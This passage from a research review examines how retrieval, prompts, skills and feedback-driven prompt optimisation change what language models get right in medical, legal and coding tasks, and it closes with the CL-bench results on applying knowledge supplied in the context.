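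The retrieval system was a common type, with one embedding search and no reranking or filtering. It searched 23.9 million articles from the medical database PubMed, along with textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and put the top 16 passages in the prompt. The researchers broke an expert answer to each question into the facts that an adequate reply must contain, 1,924 in all. Eighteen medical students and doctors then made 80,482 judgements about whether each passage supported these facts, whether the models cited the right passages, and whether the answers were correct and complete.

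Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the necessary facts. Retrieving more passages raised coverage slowly and brought in more irrelevant text.

The models then made poor use of what the search had found. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages, and Llama cited 27.4%. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The team checked a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

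Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. In one case, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used this dose to measure how the body processes the drug and did not address safety. In another, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy for a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

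Missing passages also did harm. The table shows how fully the answers covered the necessary facts, depending on what happened to the supporting passage.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

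The models more often left out a fact when the search missed the evidence for it, even though they might have stated it unaided. The retrieved passages seem to have guided what the answers covered. The first two rows are weaker evidence because a model is more likely to cite a passage for a fact it mentions, which alone would make the "cited" group look better.

### Better retrieval and stronger models

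Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the two main faults. To improve the search, they first had each model answer the question without retrieval, then used that answer and its reasoning as the search query. To filter out irrelevant passages, they trained a small model on 3,200 of the experts' judgements. They tested the system with both changes on 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are cases published in a medical journal.

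The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Benchmarks, basic retrieval | Benchmarks, enhanced | JAMA cases, basic retrieval | JAMA cases, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

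The enhanced system beat the basic one for all nine models in the benchmark test, but its advantage over no retrieval shrank as the models improved and disappeared for the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4 scored one point lower on the benchmarks with the enhanced system than without retrieval, a difference small enough to be chance, whereas the losses from basic retrieval are too large to be chance.

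Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a strong model has probably already learned most of the exam-relevant material in PubMed abstracts and textbooks, so the passages add little and the irrelevant ones can still mislead it. They also point out that their tests include little of the material hospitals most want to retrieve, such as new guidelines, internal protocols and patients' own records. No model can have learned the hospital's 7 mg/kg rule from public text. The study is therefore good evidence against adding a public medical library to a strong model by default, but it provides much less evidence about private documents.

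The improved system was still far from reliable. In a sample of the JAMA cases, 36% of the retrieved passages that Llama 3.1 8B cited were still irrelevant. In a sample of 40 dermatology patients, doctors found that the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases, the same number as with basic retrieval or no retrieval.

### Commercial legal research tools

Law firms can buy RAG systems that search large collections of cases and statutes. In 2023, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims between March and May 2024 on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

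The team, mostly at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that it could not choose questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. Legal experts graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

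Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, but only because it gave incomplete answers or no answer to more than 60% of them. It searched articles by the company's own lawyers and had no access to the wider body of cases and statutes.

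GPT-4, answering without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval probably accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and the legal research products, since Westlaw's tool appears to have used GPT-4 too. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also had their own instructions and checks, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more often.

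Many of the errors involved real documents. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described a real case by another judge. In another answer, it stated that Missouri had made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck down that law. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling.

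Legal search is difficult partly because a relevant text may not be valid. An overturned case or a rule from the wrong state may match a question word for word. An outdated hospital protocol raises the same problem. Software that records when each document took effect and which one replaced it can exclude outdated texts before the model receives them. A better embedding model may only find more of them.

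These error rates describe products from 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released a newer tool, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a version of CoCounsel that August. Neither was in the test. Mistakes have continued, though. A notice of that article on the legal research site beSpacific describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. This one case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

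The closest later comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search on 200 questions about American law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers, which dated from July 2025, without knowing who or what had produced them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialised products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher than ChatGPT on citing valid sources.

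These figures suggest that legal tools have improved, but they don't show by how much, because the questions, grading and products all differed from those in the Stanford test. Each question also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed one common source of error. Companies could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent. Scores were still an average of 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

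### Letting the model search

In the systems that Kim and colleagues tested, the software searches once and the model has to work with the result. In *agentic search*, the model controls the search. It writes a query, examines the results, and decides whether to answer, open a document in full, or search again with different words.

For the dosing question, the model might first search for the drug's brand name and find only the published guideline. It could then search for the generic name with "hospital protocol" and find last year's protocol. A model that checks the date would then search for later amendments and find the 7 mg/kg rule. It might also search for how the hospital adjusts the dose for obese patients, although the doctor did not ask about this.

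This can correct several of the errors described above. A second query can use the documents' vocabulary, which the user may not know. The model can also split a question that needs an unusual combination of documents into simpler ones, search for each separately and combine the results, which avoids some of the limits of a single vector. It can also skip the search, which might have prevented GPT-5.4's losses on the medical benchmarks. But to choose well when to search, it has to judge whether it already has the knowledge, and models often answer confidently when they lack it.

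It is unclear how much agentic search improves on a single search. Kim and colleagues did not test this, Magesh and colleagues could not examine the inner workings of the commercial tools, and Vals AI did not compare ChatGPT with a version limited to one search. A fair test would give the same model the same documents and questions, compare its results with one search and with several, and report the added time and cost. Without such a test, an agentic system's higher score may come from a stronger model or a better collection of documents.

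The enhanced medical system takes a small step in this direction by rewriting queries, since the model's own reasoning then shapes the search. In 27 JAMA cases that experts checked in detail, its top eight passages covered 41.1% of the necessary facts, compared with 33.6% for the basic system. Both the filter and the rewritten queries contributed to this improvement. But the search found nothing relevant in six cases, up from five with the basic system.

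In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection. The model first guessed a different infection, parvovirus B19, so its query mentioned parvovirus and the search returned passages about parvovirus. Nothing in them pointed to the correct diagnosis. An agent that can search again may recover from such a mistake, but only if something in the results leads it to revise its first guess.

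## What can a prompt add to a model's expertise?

A prompt can draw out knowledge that a model has already stored or supply knowledge that it lacks. Telling a model that it is an experienced pharmacist can only draw out stored knowledge, because the sentence contains no pharmacology. Pasting in the hospital's dosing protocol supplies knowledge the model lacks. In controlled tests, prompts that only draw out knowledge have had small or mixed effects, while prompts that supply it have had larger ones, mainly when the text contained something the model had not learned and could not easily find.

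### Expert roles

Many people begin a prompt with a role, such as "You are a cardiologist", hoping for a more expert answer. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested such roles on 2,410 factual questions with models from four families. Adding a role did not improve accuracy.

Giving a model a role can lower its accuracy. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five small models with several prompt styles on three sets of medical questions. Telling the model to respond as a practising physician gave the worst results. The largest drop was in Phi-3 Mini, whose accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 48.0% when asked directly to 26.5% in the role of a physician. Larger models may be less sensitive.

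Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, found that the effect of giving a model a professional role depends on the patient. They tested five medical models on the records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and on 201 descriptions of routine complaints. For each case, the model had to choose between staying at home, seeing a primary-care doctor and going to an emergency department. Adding one sentence that gave the model the role of an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points, but lowered it on the routine cases by about 10. The role probably made the models more likely to send people to hospital, which is usually right for a suspected stroke and usually wrong for a routine complaint. Describing the doctor as "bold" or "cautious" had no consistent effect. For example, one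 large model sent 72% of cases to the emergency department as a cautious doctor and 69% as a bold one.

Expert roles do change how an answer reads. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and found that the roles made answers deeper but less clear. The roles worked best for advisory questions and in fields such as medicine and psychology. The title of *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. A user who judges an answer by how expert it sounds may therefore think a role has helped when the facts are no better.

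Related facts in the prompt can help a model recall another fact, as Gekhman and colleagues showed with the kings of Nepal. A role prompt names a profession but states no related facts, which may be why it improves recall so little.

### Worked examples

A worked example is a sample question with its answer, placed in the prompt before the real question. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that, with recent strong models, examples that include step-by-step reasoning mainly affect the format of the answer. Some earlier comparisons overstated the benefit of examples because common testing software underestimated how well models solved school mathematics problems without them. Once the researchers corrected this, examples did not improve the models' reasoning, and strong models tended to ignore the examples' content.

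Examples in a prompt can lower the accuracy of models that already reason before answering. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave such models long worked solutions chosen for relevance to each problem. Accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks, and fell further as the researchers added examples. This happened even when models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were given examples from DeepSeek-R1.

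Examples help more, though unevenly, when they contain specialised information. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), a test on specialist images from materials science, 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one group of questions from 52.2% to 73.5%, but a Qwen model's accuracy fell when it received examples. *FewMMBench* (2026), a broader test with images and text, found only marginal gains for models trained to follow instructions, and relevant examples helped no more than random ones.

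Newer models can make good use of examples when the task depends on information found only in the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used prompts that arranged the names of fruits in an invented structure, with questions about which fruit was two steps to the right of another. With its reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when given 32 examples, although it could not have learned the arrangement in training.

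Examples could therefore pass on know-how that nobody has written down. Past cases with the pharmacists' answers could show which weight the hospital uses for a very obese patient.

### Whole documents

If the missing knowledge is in a document, a user can put the whole document in the prompt. An organisation can do the same with a collection of documents if it fits in the context window and leaves room for the question, the model's thinking and the answer. At the rate Anthropic gives for its current tokenizer, a 300-page manual with 400 words per page comes to about 216,000 tokens, or roughly a fifth of a one-million-token window. A hospital with two million tokens of protocols would still need a search, but the search could select a department, and the software could then put all of that department's protocols in the prompt.

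Putting every document in the prompt avoids several of the errors that a search can make. A drug's name in a heading stays with the dose below it, and the model can combine documents that no single query would have found together. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved a perfect score this way in tests by Weller and colleagues, but the 46 documents were very short, so the result does not show that the method works equally well with a million tokens.

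The main drawback of putting a whole collection in the prompt is that the model has to process all of it for each question. Software can avoid much of this work by storing the results for an opening that several prompts share and reusing them. For example, *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a system for Vietnamese education, reuses stored results for a second question about the same 169,000 tokens. Someone also has to remove or clearly date old versions, because a prompt that includes every protocol will include last year's rule of 10 mg/kg.

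### Instructions for coding agents

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file search or a command line. Programmers often give coding agents standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which is stored with the project's code and becomes part of the prompt. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, which usually describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

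These files have had little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance. Files that the agents generated lowered it by 2%, also within the range of chance, and raised costs by 23%. The difference between the two kinds of file was less likely to be due to chance.

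The agents did follow the instructions. When the instruction file mentioned uv, a package-management tool, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. But overviews of the code did not help them reach the relevant files sooner, probably because agents can search the code themselves. All the projects used Python, which models know well, and instruction files might help more with a less common language.

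In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) reached a similar result with newer models. With the full context file in every prompt, Claude Code passed one more run out of 45 than without it, and OpenAI's Codex passed one fewer out of 51. The study had only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Still, the failures suggest a reason for the result. In one case, the agent had to renew login tokens before they expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure, a design mistake that no fact about the project would have corrected.

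One file did contain a useful warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. These figures come from only five tasks, and success rates did not improve.

### Skills

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At first the agent receives only the skill's name and a short description. It can then open the main file, SKILL.md, and any other files it needs, so a large library of skills takes up little of the context window.

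*SkillsBench* (Xiangyi Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of skills. It has 87 tasks in eight domains, and most of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. The team ran each task three times with skills and three times without on each of 18 configurations, for a total of 9,396 runs. Each configuration combined a model with a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and loads its skills. Automated tests decided which runs passed. Each skill had to cover a class of problems, and the team rejected any that contained the answer to a particular task.

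Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Strong models have less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible gain that each one achieved:

share of possible gain = (with skills − without skills) / (100% − without skills)

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Share of possible gain |
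|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 31.9% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 15.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.9% |

The harness also affected the result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 61.2% in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands with the same skills.

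The gains varied by domain:

| Domain | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
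| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data. In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that gave the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and included instructions for fitting it. Skills helped less in software engineering, which is well covered in training data, and this fits the weak results for AGENTS.md files.

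Tasks with shorter skills tended to gain more. Of four groups of tasks sorted by skill length, the two with the shortest skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the one with the longest gained 0.7. The group with the longest skills had only five tasks, and the tasks differed between groups, so length may not be the cause. Tasks with up to three skills also gained more (18 to 19 points) than tasks with four or more (10.1 points).

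In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a single long file with a short main file that pointed to supporting files, keeping the content the same. The short main file led to 17 more passes in 410 attempts, a gain of about 4 percentage points. It helped when the supporting files guided the agent in building, checking or repairing its work, and helped less when success depended on an exact output format or numerical threshold. A short main file seems useful, but its effect is much smaller than the differences between the length groups in SkillsBench.

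The average gain in SkillsBench probably overstates what a typical user would get. The team rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. These averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the team's scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. The team also didn't run a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

### Skills that a model writes for itself

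A model that already stores the right procedure might be able to write its own skill. Li and colleagues tested this by having one agent inspect a task and write skills for it without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
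| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that the models wrote themselves lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Some of these skills contained errors or lacked important checks. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, one model wrote a script whose limits were too loose to catch implausible results, and it left out a cross-check that the human-written skill included.

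But bad content explains only part of the loss. In a sample of runs that Li and colleagues examined, many agents using Codex and Gemini CLI never opened the skills. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. The experiment is good evidence against this way of producing skills, but weaker evidence that models cannot write useful ones.

### Finding the right skill

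In SkillsBench, the agent's workspace already contains suitable skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) that these skills are too closely tailored to the tasks. For one flood task, three skills together gave the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days, which is most of a solution.

The team repeated 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions in April 2026, using a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table gives pass rates for two of the three models.

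| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent told to load all the benchmark's skills | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Benchmark's skills available, agent decides | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Benchmark's skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

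With only public skills to search, Claude kept a gain of 3 points, while the other two models, Qwen and Kimi K2.5, did slightly worse than with no skills.

Much of the loss came from poor selection of skills. Even with the right skills in its workspace, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when distracting skills were also present. The best search method placed about 66% of the right skills in its top five results.

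Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the agent try the task first, then combine the useful parts of the retrieved skills into new ones. When the collection included the benchmark's skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. Without those skills, the pass rate did not improve, so rewriting could not replace the missing knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark not designed for skills, searching for skills and then rewriting them raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

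Public skills did better in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026). For each of the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, the researchers searched 37,596 published skills for alternatives. A language model ranked the alternatives by relevance, and the agents tried the top five one at a time. The researchers also reranked the five by how well each supported the individual steps of the task.

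| Skill supplied | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 29.0% | 17.4% |
| Published skill ranked most relevant | 42.0% | 40.6% | 14.5% |
| Published skill with the best support for the steps | 46.4% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| Benchmark's own skill | 49.3% | 44.9% | 18.8% |

One task required the agent to clean up laboratory data with mixed units. The skill that ranked as most relevant could convert medical units, but only if the agent already knew which units it had. Another skill explained how to spot implausible values and remove incomplete rows, which the task also needed. Reranking put that skill first. Reranking's overall advantage of 4 to 6 points is modest, because it amounts to only three or four runs out of 69.

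Cheng and colleagues may have got better results than Liu and colleagues partly because they gave the agent only one skill and told the agent to use it. An organisation that knows which procedure applies can do the same.

A good procedure can still be wrong for a particular model. In a wider test with nine configurations, Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each configuration had only three attempts per condition. Others had a visible cause. For example, the skills for an exam-scheduling task recommended integer programming, a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same skills, in one case by switching to a simpler method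 when the recommended one failed.

### Prompts that improve with feedback

Software can also improve a prompt by trial and error. *GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, works in a loop:

1. The model attempts some training tasks with the current prompt, and the software records its steps, results and any feedback.
2. A language model examines these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
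3. The software tests the new prompt and keeps it if it does better. It also keeps prompts that do best on particular tasks, even if their average is lower, and uses them as starting points for further changes.

The usual alternative to editing the prompt is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A score of zero gives little information about why the model failed. But a written record of the attempt may show that the model forgot to convert pounds to kilograms, and one new line in the prompt can prevent that mistake.

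Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. It also outperformed MIPROv2, the leading earlier method for improving prompts, by more than 10%. GEPA's developers ran these comparisons themselves and limited GRPO to 24,000 attempts. The results show that a prompt can improve with relatively few attempts, but they don't show how much further GRPO would improve beyond that limit.

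*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, builds a list of lessons called a playbook. A *generator* attempts the task, a *reflector* draws lessons from the attempt, and a *curator* adds any that are missing from the playbook. The curator does not rewrite the existing entries. *RIZZ* (2026), which builds on ACE, explains that repeated rewriting can wear away useful detail. *DeepEdu-F* gives the process as a formula:

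P_{t+1} = Apply(P_t, Δ_t), with φ_{t+1} = φ_t

P_t is the playbook after t tasks, Δ_t is the set of edits from the latest task, and φ is the weights, which never change. In the version *AgentStream* (2026) uses, each entry also has counts of how often it has helped and misled the agent. A hospital's playbook might contain the entry "Check for a later amendment before using a protocol", which has helped nine times and misled the agent once.

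Later users of ACE have run into practical problems. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) notes that ACE's released code only adds entries and does not effectively prune or combine them, so the playbook can grow too long. It therefore limits the playbook to 100 entries. *RIZZ* keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task, because a rule that helps with one kind may harm another. Both works propose their own methods, so neither independently repeats the original experiments.

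GEPA and ACE revise a prompt using the results of attempts at the task, whereas the models in SkillsBench wrote their skills before anyone had attempted it. With the right feedback, GEPA and ACE can add knowledge that the model never had. If pharmacists corrected the model's doses for several patients, for example by changing 700 mg to 490 mg for the 70 kg patient, the model could work out the hospital's rule of 7 mg/kg and add it to the prompt.

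## Does a model correctly apply knowledge it has been given?

Retrieval and prompts can supply the right document, but the model still has to use it correctly. Suppose the hospital's protocol gives the dose as 7 mg/kg on its first page and says on its ninth page that any dose above 450 mg needs a pharmacist's approval. A model that answers 490 mg for the 70 kg patient without mentioning approval has found the dosing rule and done the arithmetic correctly, but a nurse who followed its answer would break the protocol.

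Researchers measure this ability with tasks that require information supplied in the input and almost certainly absent from the weights. Strong models usually answer a single question about a supplied text correctly, but they are much less reliable when an answer must satisfy many of the text's requirements at once.

### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released the most detailed test, CL-bench, in February 2026. It measures what they call *context learning*, the ability to acquire new knowledge from the input and apply it to a task.

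Specialists wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have learned in training. Some are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents. Others alter real material, such as a scientific definition, or draw on obscure or very recent documents. Writing each context and its tasks took about 20 hours. The inputs average 10,400 tokens, with a maximum of 65,000, so they fit easily in the context windows of current models.

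The benchmark has 1,899 tasks, about four for each context, and just over half build on earlier tasks in the same conversation. For each task, the specialists wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, called *rubrics*. GPT-5.1 checks a model's answer against each one, and the model solves the task only if its answer meets them all.

Dou and colleagues ran ten models three times each, with reasoning turned on. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The table gives the results for five of the models.

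| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

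These models date from 2025 and are well behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. However, GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5.1, partly because it more often lost track of chains of cause and effect and broke constraints stated in the text.

The tasks depend on the supplied text. Without it, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks in the original study, a result *ContextGuard* (2026) also reports.

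All ten models did worst in the data and simulations category, where they solved about 12% of tasks on average. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the category's need for *induction*, working out a general law from particular observations, such as the paths of electrons in a magnetic field. The other three categories mostly require a model to apply rules stated in the text.

The detailed scores only partly support that explanation. On tasks with experimental data, which plainly call for induction, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, more than either model solved overall. The low scores came from tasks with observational records, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and from simulated environments, where most models solved fewer than 11%. This category also had the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens.

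Even within one subject, the form of the knowledge affected how many tasks the models solved. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about regulations laid out like a reference manual, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. The models did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and deciding which principles apply. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the difference was more than 25 percentage points.

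### How the models failed

Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in failed answers by type. A model could ignore something in the text, misuse it, or break an instruction about the answer's format. Many answers contained more than one type.

| Model | Ignored the text | Misused the text | Wrong format | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 1.5% |
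| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 1.2% |

Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the text less often, but all ten models had a misuse rate of at least 60%. More reasoning helped only a little. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its overall score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

A model can both ignore and misuse a text in the same task. In one example, a model was given the documentation for a fictional company's delivery drones and had to turn operators' requests into code using only the functions described there. An operator asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998 in gusting wind, and told the model to skip the safety checks by calling force_launch_override().

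Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a function that did not exist. It then wrote a safe alternative but left out Safety_request_airspace(), which the documentation requires for legal clearance, even though its explanation mentioned the related error code. It also did not enter the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four requirements. Gemini found the relevant part of the documentation but did not turn it into a complete, usable procedure.

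### What strict scoring hides

All-or-nothing scoring makes the results look worse than a count of individual requirements would. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 16.6 requirements, it would solve about 17% of tasks.

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.1, this time with medium reasoning effort, met 76.0% of the individual requirements but solved 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single requirement. If one miss per task were allowed, the share of tasks solved would rise to about 37%.

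Whether CL-bench's strict score is fair depends on the requirement, because the score weights serious and minor failures equally. An answer that omits a drone's legal clearance is useless, however good the rest is, but a user can easily move a misplaced heading.

Strict scoring also magnifies grading mistakes. Dou and colleagues had people check GPT-5.1's grading of 100 answers and found it more than 90% accurate. But if the grader wrongly rejected 1% of the requirements that an answer met, about 15% of perfect answers to a typical task would fail. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an answer would satisfy a user.

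### Requirements that the question does not mention

Zhong and colleagues also asked what the failed requirements had in common. They sorted these requirements into *content*, which is what the answer has to state, and *specifications*, which are local rules about its form, procedure, checks or required actions. In one of their examples, a 40,000-token document describes a stream of numbered events, and the user asks for a log of anomalies. If an event number is missing, reporting it is a content requirement, while the document's rule that the log must then contain the exact phrase "Sequence_Gap_Warning" is a specification.

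GPT-5.1 and a rule-based program independently classified the requirements. They agreed that 55.4% were specifications and 22.6% were content, and the rest were ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the task or its context, usually to an explicit statement. Only 0.4% had no basis there, and in most of the remaining cases the text was too short to judge. The models were therefore failing on requirements they could have discovered, rather than on graders' unstated preferences.

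Of the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 missed by one requirement, 75.3% failed on a specification, the type of requirement that Zhong and colleagues consider the main bottleneck. But across the benchmark, GPT-5.1 met a slightly larger share of specifications (76.7%) than of content requirements (73.4%). Specifications seem to cause most failures because there are so many of them and missing one is enough to fail a task.

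Twelve existing methods did little to help. They included several forms of retrieval, reorganising the context, and having the model criticise its own answer. Their scores ranged from 19.0% to 23.3%, and none beat putting the whole context in the prompt by more than 0.8 points. A likely reason is that a search based on the user's question finds passages about that question and may miss a general rule stated elsewhere. Differences of a few points could also be chance, because the comparison appears to have used only 300 tasks. The paper describes a test on all 1,899, but each of the twelve scores matches a whole number of correct answers out of 300.

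The team's own remedy, *private specification-contract induction* (PSCI), uses the same model in four steps:

1. The model lists the obligations that the context places on the answer, including formats, checks, order and exact wording.
2. It writes a draft with this list, the "contract", in its prompt.
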